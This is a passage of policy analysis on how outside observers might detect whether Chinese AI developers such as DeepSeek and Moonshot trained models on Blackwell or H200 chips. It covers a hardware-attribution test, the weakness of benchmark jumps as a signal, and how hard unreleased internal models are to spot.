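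Strong evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells came more than six months after the release, so anyone who required evidence of that quality had no warning. Analysts could do better next time, now that the test exists. Unemployment Labs found a small Blackwell-made part in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, Moonshot's first full Blackwell model. Anyone who had tested K2.7-Code the day it came out would have learned that Moonshot had access to Blackwells before K3 appeared.

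The test wouldn't help with the Hong Kong stockpile, because it can't distinguish H200s from the older Hopper chips that Chinese developers already have. Observers would have to infer an H200 inflow from the model's size, if the developer disclosed it.

V4's performance wasn't a clear signal either. The Council on Foreign Relations judged V4 probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performing comparably on most public tests. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could analyse had been trained on the older Hopper chips. An observer watching only for a jump in test scores could have missed DeepSeek's move to Blackwells.

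A developer may also supply its best model only to the government, or keep it for internal use such as writing code, generating training data or helping with research. The new capability exists once training and post-training end, even if the model is never released. If a developer began using its model internally at the end of the main training run, each warning time in the middle case would be two months shorter. Observers would have six months' warning for the licensed inflow and none for the overseas inflow, and they would detect the smuggled inflow three months after internal use began.

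Outsiders have few ways to detect an unreleased model. They might notice that a company known to have a large cluster had published nothing that needed one, but the company could be using the chips for experiments or to serve customers. A much better small model might also be a sign, because the developer could have trained it on the outputs of a larger private model, but better methods could produce the same improvement. If a model stays secret, evidence that the chips arrived may be the only public warning.
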